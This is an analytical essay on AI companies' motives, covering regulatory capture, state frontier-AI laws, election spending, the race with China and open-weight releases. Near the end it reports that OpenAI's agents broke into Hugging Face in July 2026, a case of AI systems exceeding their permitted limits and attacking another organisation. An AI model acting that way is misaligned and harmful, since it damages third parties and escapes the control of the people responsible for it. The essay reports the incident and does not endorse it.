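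Anthropic's listing on 19 November greatly increased what its founders have to lose. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts the combined stakes of Amodei and his six co-founders at nearly $150 billion at the offer price. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), they also sold more than 23 million shares, worth about $1.9 billion at $83 each. The shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the training delay, which seems to count against the idea that caution is a sacrifice. But index funds had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the announcement.

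Anthropic's founders can't blame their shareholders if they fail to stop. Mowshowitz explains that a special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many shares the public buys. The company's commitments to suppliers are a bigger obstacle to stopping. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic has committed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers whatever happens to its business. That is nearly 13 years of revenue at its early 2026 pace, so a long pause might ruin the company.

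Anthropic said that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety. Some safety work needs little computing, so the figure understates the effort, but it is low for a company that considers extinction a serious possibility. The record as a whole counts against the theory that the warnings are only marketing, because a company interested only in sales would have had little reason to hold back Mythos for four months, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would make a sacrifice big enough to threaten its survival.

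### People who profit from dismissing the danger

Those who call the warnings exaggerated often have money at stake too. Andreessen and Sacks are venture capitalists. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly rebuked Amodei for wanting to restrict chip exports to China. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, which depends on people being free to share models. Companies that publish open weights would lose their main way of competing if lawmakers decided open models were too dangerous. Yeni Şafak cites an Epoch AI estimate that the best open models are only about four months behind the closed ones. A Chinese open model costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic therefore has a reason to exaggerate the danger of open models, and its rivals have a reason to play it down.

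The same arithmetic applies to reassurance. Suppose an open-weights company has a 95% chance of saying that AI is safe if there is no danger, and a 70% chance of saying so if there is. Someone who put the chance of danger at 20% should lower it to about 16% on hearing the reassurance. The company's interest makes its reassurance weak evidence, but doesn't make it false.

Some companies could both gain and lose from warnings about AI. Nvidia and several other chip companies bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the listing, so they profit if Anthropic does well, even if its warnings are the reason. They would still lose from any slowdown that reduced demand for chips, and their interest in avoiding one is probably larger.

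Just as frightened developers can be asked to stop, a company that considers the danger negligible can be asked to promise to pay for any large-scale harm its models cause. By its own estimate, the promise would cost almost nothing. A refusal wouldn't prove that the company was insincere, because it might reasonably fear lawsuits over smaller accidents. And if the company were wrong about the danger, it couldn't keep the promise, because no company has enough money to compensate people for a catastrophe.

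## What lobbying and legislation show about regulatory capture

The bills an AI company backs or fights are better evidence of what it wants than its executives' warnings of catastrophe, which don't commit it to anything. A bill has to specify which companies it covers, what they must do and what happens if they don't. The European Union and several American states have now written enough legislation to test the claim that developers use fear of catastrophe to capture their regulators.

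### What each motive predicts

A developer that wants rules in order to shut out rivals should favor rules that are expensive to follow and that cover small companies and publishers of free models. It should dislike exemptions for start-ups.

If a developer wants rules mainly because they make it look respectable, it should prefer rules that cost little to comply with. Disclosure rules are ideal because the company can publish what it already does and then tell customers that the government regulates it. It should also want a federal law that preempts, or overrides, stricter state laws.

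A developer that simply dislikes constraint should oppose both kinds of rule. It should most want the federal government to override the state laws without replacing them.

Critics of the companies tend to leave out the possibility that a developer may really fear a catastrophe. Such a developer should accept rules that cost it money, provided they also bind its leading rivals, and it shouldn't mind exempting companies too small to train a dangerous model.

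Some of these predictions overlap. For example, a frightened company and one that only wants to look respectable would both support a disclosure law. So the details to watch are who is exempt, whether outsiders check what companies disclose, and whether a federal law overrides state laws.

### What researchers have found about AI lobbying

The main study of capture in AI policy is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024). In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each with academics, congressional staff and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed the experts a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. They count an outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest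 and results from industry influence, so persuading legislators to pass a good law is not capture.

Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews named agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Direct advocacy, from private meetings to dinners, came up in 13 interviews. Academia, where researchers depend on companies for money and computing power, came up in 10, and companies' control over what outsiders know about their systems came up in nine. Technology executives' status among politicians and influence over the media each came up in seven.

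In the agenda-setting these experts described, companies rarely invoked extinction. The experts said companies told policymakers that regulation would make America lose an arms race with China, or that safety and innovation were at odds. Some did worry that voluntary safety policies, including Anthropic's, would become the template for the law. That worry is closer to the capture argument, though it is about companies choosing mild rules, not severe ones.

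Most of the experts feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Experts in only three interviews discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said developers hadn't yet managed to commercialise their products, so they weren't aiming to protect them through regulation. Developers have since found many paying customers, so that expert might answer differently today. The other thought it made no sense to talk of regulatory barriers to entry when a training run costs a billion dollars.

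Most interviewees also thought that American AI policy was not yet captured. Wei and colleagues caution that they did not choose their experts at random and that companies' behaviour may change as laws take effect. Their counts show how many experts noticed a channel of influence, not how much it changed any law, and experts outside the companies can't report influence they never hear about. Still, the study counts against treating "regulatory capture" as another name for big companies asking for strict rules.

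Metcalf (2025) is more worried about safety rules themselves. In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, published in *AI & Society*, he argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, even though researchers, politicians and the public all support safety rules. He also explores the injustices that captured rules could create and criticises some proposed remedies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, cites him for three conditions that make AI prone to capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

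Those conditions are real, but an agency that depends on a company for its information can be talked into a needless rule or out of a necessary one. Metcalf's argument is therefore a good reason to watch safety laws closely, but it doesn't show whether anyone has captured one.

American agencies publish the comments they receive on proposed rules, so researchers can inspect this channel of influence directly. If companies were capturing regulators through information, they might flood agencies with technical material that nobody else could produce. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for this in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence than the others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research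 and law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of capture. But the study doesn't cover private meetings, and companies that can arrange them have less need to cite evidence in public comments.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) use a much broader idea of capture, which includes ignoring existing laws and exaggerating what AI can do. They labelled 249 instances of such tactics in 100 news articles. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16% of the 100 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15%. Fear of catastrophe is not among the 11 recurring justifications they describe.

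This fits what the interviewed experts said, but the sample is weak evidence. The researchers were looking for stories that excuse companies from rules, so they were less likely to record stories that companies used to ask for rules. The labelling also involved a lot of judgement. The two annotators initially chose exactly the same labels for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35, and they settled their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues don't claim that any of the tactics changed a law.

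### Six proposals and who backed them

Most of these laws measure a model by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations is ten times the European one of 10²⁵, so it covers fewer models.

| Proposal | Who it covers | Supporters | Opponents | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2023 draft) | General-purpose models; the final Act of 2024 puts extra duties on those above 10²⁵ operations | OpenAI, for a separate category of "foundation models" | OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, on treating general-purpose AI as high-risk | Legislators left out the high-risk label and set narrower duties |
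| California SB 1047 (2024) | Models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million to train | Elon Musk; Anthropic, lukewarmly, after changes | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Legislators dropped a new state agency and limited lawsuits before any harm; the governor vetoed the bill |
| Moratorium on state AI laws (2025) | Every state, for ten years | US Chamber of Commerce | Anthropic; 17 Republican governors; many state officials | The ban became a condition on federal money; the Senate removed it |
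| California SB 53 (2025) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Anthropic | Technology trade groups; OpenAI withheld its endorsement | Legislators dropped outside audits |
| New York RAISE Act (signed 2025) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; the revenue line of $500 million replaced one based on training costs | OpenAI and Anthropic, at signing | Andreessen Horowitz and its allies | A ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models went, and fines shrank |
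| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | OpenAI, Anthropic | TechNet, on audits | Annual outside audits stayed in |

OpenAI's conduct in Europe was an early reason for suspicion. In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, the company argued in a paper sent to EU officials that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system" (quoted in eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied*, 2023). The new law was to place the heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Microsoft and Google had already argued that those duties should fall on companies that put AI to a risky use, rather than on the often larger companies that build general-purpose models. OpenAI's paper became public in June 2023, when *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) contrasted it with the company's public calls for stronger rules.

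The contrast is a little less damning than it looks, because OpenAI wrote the paper about eight months before Sam Altman asked Congress to license powerful models, and the paper concerned a model already on sale, while Altman was mostly talking about more capable future ones. A company could sincerely hold both views, but they would also suit a company that wanted strict rules only for future models.

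Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts* concludes that the lobbying worked, because the text EU legislators approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose AI as inherently high-risk. The text instead put more limited duties on the makers of foundation models, a category OpenAI had encouraged. This is reasonable evidence of influence, though legislators may have had their own reasons for preferring the narrower text.

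Whatever its cause, a decision to put the burden of safety on a model's users can reduce overall safety. Suppose a developer would put 6 units of effort into making its model safe, and a hospital software company that adapts the model would put in 2. A new law requires the software company to put in at least 4. The developer, knowing this, cuts its own effort to 3, and the total falls from 8 to 7. These numbers are invented, but *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that badly designed minimum standards can have this effect. The paper also finds that better-designed rules can improve safety and leave both companies better off, so its result is not an argument against rules in general.

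California's SB 1047 was a much harder test for the developers. It would have required them to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut their models down, and the state could have sued them if a model caused a disaster. OpenAI argued that Congress, rather than California, should deal with such dangers. Anthropic asked for changes to the bill, got many of them, and then told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Google and Meta opposed the bill.

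The leading developers could have had costly rules through this bill if they had wanted them. The bill arguably wouldn't have helped them against start-ups, because it covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. But its opponents complained loudly that it would discourage companies from publishing open weights, since a developer might be liable for what other people did with them. OpenAI sold access to closed models and would have gained if fewer companies published open weights, yet it opposed the bill. That is difficult to explain if its main aim was to use safety rules against open models.

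The later state laws are milder. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the Illinois law requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents within 72 hours, protect whistleblowers and pay for an independent audit every year. California and New York have similar rules on plans and incidents but don't require an annual audit. The heaviest duties in Illinois start at $500 million in revenue, and National Law Review expects the law to cover only a handful of companies for now.

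At least in the United States, fear of catastrophe has produced laws aimed at a few very large companies, which must pay for the audits. These laws would do little to help an executive who wanted to crush start-ups. The state law that reaches many ordinary businesses, signed in Colorado in 2024, addresses discrimination rather than catastrophe. It puts duties on companies that build or use AI to make decisions about jobs, housing and credit.

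These duties may apply to more developers over time. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but analysts expect about 30 in 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue threshold will still exempt smaller developers from the heaviest duties, but not a company that has only just crossed it.

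OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill as "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country". On the day the Illinois House passed it, the company published a safety framework designed to match the laws of all three states. This fits fairly well with a motive that a former congressional staffer had described to Wei and colleagues. The staffer said large companies may want the law to copy what they already do, so that they spend little more and their competitors have to catch up. Anthropic had been publishing a safety policy since 2023, so a law requiring one also cost it less than it cost a rival without one.

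The audits count somewhat against the view that these companies wanted only the appearance of regulation. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that the bill would require private auditors to make "highly subjective" judgements. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill with the audits included. But the audits don't start until 2028, and they check whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

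Judging by their positions, the developers don't seem to share a single motive. Anthropic asked for a weaker SB 1047, then backed SB 53 and SB 315 and opposed the moratorium, which is roughly how a company would behave if it were frightened or wanted the law to follow its own practice. OpenAI fought the strictest bill and came to support state laws once they were milder and close to inevitable, which looks more like a search for respectability. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in many AI start-ups, has behaved much like a firm that dislikes constraint, although it says it would accept a light federal law.

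Nobody on this list behaved quite as the exclusion theory predicts. But none of these bills would have required a licence, which is the control over entry that Altman and Microsoft asked for in 2023. We can't know whether companies would fight for a licensing law until a legislature seriously considers one.

Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, and that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. A company risks little by endorsing regulation if another group is lobbying against it.

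### Money in elections

In early 2024, experts in only four of the 17 interviews considered donations an important channel of influence in AI policy. Another expert expected them to become important, and they soon did.

In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future with commitments of more than $100 million. It is a super PAC, a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The group wants one national policy instead of different state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own groups with tens of millions of dollars to support candidates friendly to the industry.

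The largest known contribution from a developer on the other side came from Anthropic, which announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action. The group supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and opposes federal attempts to cancel state laws without replacing them with strong national rules. Leading the Future began with at least five times as much as Anthropic gave.

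Most of this money went to opposing strict rules, which is evidence against the view that developers as a group want them. It does fit the theory that many of them want light federal rules that replace the state ones. OpenAI's position is particularly awkward because the company endorses state safety laws while its president, Brockman, pays to defeat the author of one. Brockman gave his money as an individual, but voters can reasonably wonder whether his donations or the company's endorsements better reflect what OpenAI wants.

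There are reasons to be suspicious of Anthropic's money too. A $20 million gift that is large for a politician is tiny for a company of Anthropic's size, and candidates who favour safety rules may also favour the kind that Anthropic already follows. Still, the gift supported a position that exposes the company to more regulation. Anyone who says Anthropic wants rules only to hurt its competitors needs to identify those rules and competitors.

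### The case that weak rules are the real capture

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the technology industry, has long argued that the public should worry less about companies asking for strict rules and more about companies writing weak ones. Three of its researchers, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), made this case in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* in June 2025, when Congress was debating the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

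They opposed the moratorium, and so did Amodei, who had just published an article in the New York Times asking for federal transparency rules instead. But they had reservations about him as an ally, because they feared that Congress would require companies to disclose a few things and then forbid states to require anything more. A company could then carry on as it liked and point to the law as proof that it was behaving responsibly. They thought this would be as harmful as having no regulation.

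Their argument rests partly on precedent. In 2019, when many people were calling for bans on facial recognition, several technology companies stopped resisting regulation and began to say they supported it. Washington State then passed a law with Microsoft's backing. Brennan and colleagues say the law relies on optional audits and consultation, whereas many campaigners had wanted to stop the police using the technology at all. *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* likewise treats the law as an apparent case of capture, and says one of Microsoft's aims was to remove a ban from consideration.

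They also point to how quickly OpenAI's position changed. Altman told Congress in May 2023 that regulation was essential, and fifteen months later OpenAI was lobbying against SB 1047. By 2025 the company was proposing that any federal requirements on AI companies be voluntary. Brennan and colleagues want firm bans on the worst uses, testing before release, limits on the collection of personal data, and strong antitrust enforcement.

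*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) makes a related argument about safety research. It examines how companies present technical measures, including alignment techniques, as answers to public concerns, and how these measures can help the companies influence or avoid the law. A regulator who believes that engineers have the problem under control may settle for a voluntary standard. Safety work could plausibly weaken regulation in this way even if the work is useful.

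Supporters of the state laws reply that a company's support doesn't make a law bad. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* made this point in 2023, when people were calling almost any safety rule regulatory capture, and noted that some smaller challengers also wanted the government to act. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he accused many in Washington of being "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation".

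Another reply is that disclosure gives the authorities something to enforce. Until recently, a company that broke its own safety policy faced only criticism. From January 2027, the Illinois law will prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risks or about following the published framework, and the state's attorney general can take offenders to court. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said that such rules would stop developers from quietly cutting back on safety to keep up with competitors.

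That is a real improvement, but the Illinois law still lets a developer weaken its framework, provided it publishes material changes within 30 days. Even if the law had been in force in February 2026, Anthropic could have dropped its pledge to pause as long as it disclosed the change publicly, which it did.

The most important reply is that mild laws haven't so far prevented stronger ones. California dropped outside audits from SB 53 in 2025, but Illinois required them less than a year later, so disclosure seems to have been a first step toward stricter rules. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois together make up about 40% of the American AI market, so a requirement in one of them can affect how a company behaves everywhere.

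But the AI Now researchers mainly feared a weak law combined with a federal override, and Congress hasn't passed that combination, though it came close to passing an override with no federal rules attached. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports that the Senate version would have cut states off from $500 million in broadband and AI infrastructure funding if they regulated AI. Seventeen Republican governors objected, along with state legislators and attorneys general from both parties, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although a president can't repeal a state law by himself.

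So states could go beyond disclosure because they kept the power to do so. If Congress took that power away in return for a modest national standard, the argument from Illinois would no longer help the standard's supporters. The autumn 2026 proposals for a national law face the same problem. One test of whether a developer wants protection from catastrophe or just cover is whether it would accept a federal law that sets a minimum and lets states add to it. A company that wants cover has strong reason to object to the extra state rules, while one that fears catastrophe has little reason to unless the rules are badly designed or contradict each other.

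### What happened after Europe's data protection law

A law can favour large companies even if they never asked for it. The best evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied its effect on companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. They recorded which suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after the law took effect.

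A week after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, websites were using about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than big ones, and concentration among the suppliers rose by about 17%. Most of the increase came from the growing relative shares of companies owned by Google and Facebook.

This didn't require Google or Facebook to capture anyone. They were among the law's main targets, and regulators later fined both. A plausible explanation is that a website owner who might be punished for a supplier's mistakes feels safer with a big supplier that has lawyers. If so, customers' caution hurt the small companies more than the cost of complying did.

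People who warn about capture can fairly cite this study as evidence that a well-meant law may help the biggest companies, but it doesn't show that the effect lasts. By the end of 2018, the number of suppliers and their concentration had largely returned to their starting levels, except in advertising, which regulators had watched most closely. The study measured concentration among suppliers to websites, so the 17% rise it found doesn't measure any change in Google's and Facebook's power elsewhere.

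The comparison with AI is closest where a law makes ordinary businesses responsible for the AI they use, as Colorado's law does for some decisions and the EU AI Act does for high-risk uses. A small company that must answer for a biased hiring tool may well buy it from the best-known supplier. Microsoft and Google asked Europe to put the burden on the businesses that use AI, and such a rule could have sent cautious customers to them, whether or not they had thought of that.

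The comparison with GDPR is weaker for the laws about catastrophe. GDPR covered companies of every size, while California, New York and Illinois put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. These states' laws also don't punish customers for choosing an unaudited supplier, though customers could still come to prefer audited ones. Once the first audit summaries appear in Illinois in 2028, a bank or hospital might decide to buy only from developers that have one, and a small developer would then have to pay for an audit that the law doesn't require.

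## How fear of concentrated power is used to justify building and releasing AI

Critics usually suspect AI companies of using the fear of catastrophe to gain power. But companies also appeal to the fear of concentrated power, and they do so to justify building stronger AI sooner or handing it to more people, either of which could bring a catastrophe closer. The argument usually goes like this:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI whatever we do.
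2. Whoever is likely to get there first would hold too much power, or would abuse it.
3. If we build it first, or spread it widely, that rival will have less power.
4. So we should build it or spread it.

None of these steps mentions catastrophe, so a person can accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion, because building or spreading more AI may add more danger than it removes. The first premise also discourages people from looking for alternatives to racing, since there would be no race to win if governments could stop everyone from building such a system. Founders of new laboratories, people who want to outrace China and supporters of open weights have all relied on some version of this argument.

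### Founding a rival laboratory

OpenAI's founders made this argument to each other before the company existed. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology on behalf of the world. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online collection of emails released through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and on the company's blog.

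Google had owned DeepMind, Demis Hassabis's London laboratory, since 2014. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if the laboratory won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two months later he wrote that he and his colleagues had created OpenAI to keep any one company or person from controlling AI.

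The emails offer little evidence that DeepMind was worse than anyone else. Nando de Freitas, who worked there and reported to Hassabis, called most of the claims about it in the emails "absolute rubbish", according to The Decoder. Musk's complaint at the trial was about Google's co-founder Larry Page. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission* reports his testimony that Page didn't mind if AI wiped out humanity so long as AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for objecting. This account relies on Musk's memory of a private conversation. But even if Google's scientists meant well, the founders had reason to worry about how much one company held. Musk also testified that Google had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent", as AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports.

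Keeping AI out of Google's hands still left the question of who would control OpenAI. Altman's early plan put five people in charge, including himself and Musk. In his words, "the 5 of us would decide" if it wasn't obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world. By 2017 the founders wanted much more money for computers and were negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" of it, but that this would change quickly, leaving him with about a quarter of the influence on a large board.

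Two of the other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, doubted it. In September they told Musk that the plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most mental work). They wrote that they shared his worry that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", so it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. In the same email they told Altman that they didn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive. Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over, and he left the board in 2018.

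Musk later sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman for abandoning the nonprofit mission, and the case came to trial in Oakland in April 2026. Altman testified that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they didn't think one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". He also said Musk at one point asked for 90% of the shares (The Irish Times, *Elon Musk made ‘hair-raising’ demands for control of OpenAI, Sam Altman testifies*, 2026). According to Altman, when Musk's co-founders asked what would happen if he died, Musk said control might pass to his children.

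Musk testified that he could have started OpenAI as an ordinary company but chose a nonprofit for the public good. But in 2023 he launched a for-profit AI company, xAI, and the judge remarked to the lawyers that he was building in "the exact same space" despite the risks he described. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, testified that a group led by xAI made an offer for OpenAI in February 2025, six months after Musk sued (Geo News' *OpenAI chief Altman says Elon Musk wanted control of ChatGPT maker* (2026)).

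The trial didn't settle who was right. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). The 2017 emails are better evidence than the testimony, which came from bitter rivals with billions of dollars at stake, because the emails' writers were trying to persuade one another rather than a jury. The emails suggest that the fear of one person controlling AI was sincere, and that people who unite to keep a rival from controlling AI can soon come to fear that a partner will control it.

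The new laboratories dispersed power among companies. Google no longer dominates the field, and customers can choose among several leading developers. But each of those companies may still have leaders whom nobody can check or remove. OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within a week. Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, report that board members and executives testified about Altman's resistance to the board's oversight.

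The new laboratories almost certainly sped up the race as well. Musk told The Economist that founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, had accelerated AI against his intentions (The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026)). According to MyJoyOnline, he said, "It just seems like all roads lead to acceleration of AI," and added that one could be sad about it or "join the club".

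Dario Amodei recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that Anthropic held back its first model for roughly six months, partly because it wasn't sure it wanted to start a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and Google opened its own chatbot to the public less than four months later. Anthropic's restraint delayed the race only briefly because another new laboratory was willing to release a model first.

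Defenders of the founders can reply that Google was already working on such systems and might have moved just as fast out of public view. This can't be tested. But the founders knew that racing was dangerous. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI wasn't willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". Yet six months earlier Sutskever had listed an "overwhelming hardware advantage" among the things OpenAI needed. The founders had decided they needed a big lead, even though they had started OpenAI to stop one company from dominating AI.

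Stuart Russell told the court that the winner-take-all struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity. Musk's lawyers were paying him $5,000 an hour to testify, but he had been warning about AI since 2014 without being paid by them.

### Outracing China

By July 2017 OpenAI's founders were worried about China as well as Google. Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a news article about Beijing's AI plans for 2030 and wrote, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." Brockman agreed, and proposed moving from a nonprofit to a for-profit company and eventually to a government project. Musk's remark could also support an argument against racing, because rivals can steal what the first developer builds.

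Amodei makes the fullest case for staying ahead of China in his January 2026 essay. He expects each generation of AI to help design the next, so a country that gets ahead may keep pulling away. It would outsmart the countries left behind at every turn, in a contest "similar to a war between humans and mice". If the leading country were an autocracy, he thinks the result could be a global totalitarian dictatorship. He therefore wants the United States and its democratic allies to achieve predominance in powerful AI, so they can defend themselves against autocracies and limit their abuses.

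The United States can widen the gap with China by having its companies go faster, or by slowing China down through refusing to sell it chips, chip-making tools and data centres. The premise that the Chinese government must not lead supports both policies. But they differ for someone who also fears catastrophe, because going faster brings dangerous systems sooner, while export controls needn't, and may give the leader time to be careful. Amodei calls withholding chips perhaps the most important single action available, because China is several years behind the United States in producing advanced chips in quantity.

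In 2025 he explained why the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap model hadn't changed his mind. He said the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly fourfold every year, so cheap models are to be expected, but a developer with more chips can still train a better one at any given time. At that rate, a country with a tenth of its rival's computing power would reach each level about 1.7 years later (log 10 ÷ log 4), once the cost had fallen tenfold.

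The real gap seems to be much smaller. Chinese start-ups lead in open-weight models, according to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, and Epoch AI has estimated that the best open models are about four months behind the closed ones. By Amodei's figure, the gap would be four months only if the follower had more than 60% of the leader's computing power. Chinese developers may make up some of the difference through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of doing this, according to Chan (2026) in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*. If distillation works well, American advances also help Chinese companies, so going faster widens the American lead less than one would expect.

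Opponents of a slowdown start from the same fear. Zuckerberg argued in August 2026 that falling behind could become a larger and longer-lasting threat to national security than the individual risks of developing AI (Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*). He wants to keep the export controls on chips, but he also wants American companies to publish more of their models and the government to accept distillation. Chinese companies could take advantage of both. Others disagree with him about chips and cite competition with China as a reason to sell them there, because they want the world to depend on American technology. Amodei compares this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then bragging that Boeing made the missile casings.

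Fear of China is a stronger argument against pausing alone than against pausing together. If American companies are four months ahead and stop for six, they lose their lead unless Chinese companies stop too.

One objection to Amodei's plan, which he partly accepts, is that a coalition with predominance in AI would itself hold concentrated power. He would let democracies use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", but forbid them to use it for mass surveillance or mass propaganda against their own citizens. He also fears having too few "fingers on the button" of autonomous weapons. But a government that thinks it is losing a race will be tempted to relax such limits, and Amodei admits that some democracies' safeguards against abuse are already eroding.

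People who favour negotiation can argue that China's leaders don't want to lose control of AI either. A ruler who cares above all about staying in power has an especially good reason to fear a system that might not obey him. Amodei is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, but he reasons similarly about bioweapons, where he sees some chance of a worldwide agreement because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks".

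There is a good case for extending that reasoning to loss of control, but countries would be more tempted to cheat. A country that secretly kept training its models might gain a permanent advantage, while few countries would expect to gain much from a plague. Yet the Soviet Union still signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to make them.

Supporters of negotiation can answer that training frontier models takes huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, which should be harder to hide than a germ laboratory. The United States and the Soviet Union also limited their nuclear missiles without trusting each other, because each could count many of the other's. An AI agreement would need inspectors who could detect cheating before the cheater gained a decisive lead, and a gap of a few months would leave them little time. Export controls could also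 help, because the United States could offer access to chips in return for inspections.

### Releasing open weights

A company or country that wins the race to build powerful AI holds the power it feared a rival would have. Supporters of open weights want to avoid this by releasing models for anyone to use.

The strongest case for open weights starts from the power of a closed developer, which decides who may use its model, for what and at what price, and can change those terms overnight. Nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded. Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026, runs on a single consumer graphics card or a powerful laptop, according to Financial Express' *Meta launches AI model that runs on your PC*, so a doctor or a dissident could use it without sending anyone their data. Outside researchers can also examine the parameters for flaws or hidden loyalties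 without the developer's permission, though parameters are still hard to interpret.

Supporters of open release gained a strong example in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face had to defend itself with a Chinese open-weight model because the developers of closed models restrict their use in cybersecurity. OpenAI was one of those developers, so a victim that relied only on closed models would have depended partly on the company whose agents were attacking it.

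In an essay published that August, Zuckerberg objected to the idea that people can be safe from AI only under "an extreme concentration of power", Business Standard reports. Brockman had written in 2016 that wide distribution might make people safer, because many agents with "about the same capabilities" could keep any one bad actor in check.

That works best when defence is about as easy as attack. Hugging Face could use an AI model to fight off an intrusion, but a model that helps one person make a virus doesn't let the neighbours stop it from spreading. Amodei said in 2025 that sufficiently capable models without safeguards could raise the number of people able to do such harm from tens of thousands to tens of millions. Suppose one in a million of those people would try. The expected number of attackers would be 0.03 among 30,000 people and 30 among 30 million. The rate is invented, and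 the example assumes the model is as helpful as Amodei fears, but it shows why somebody can trust almost everyone and still not want everyone to have such a model.

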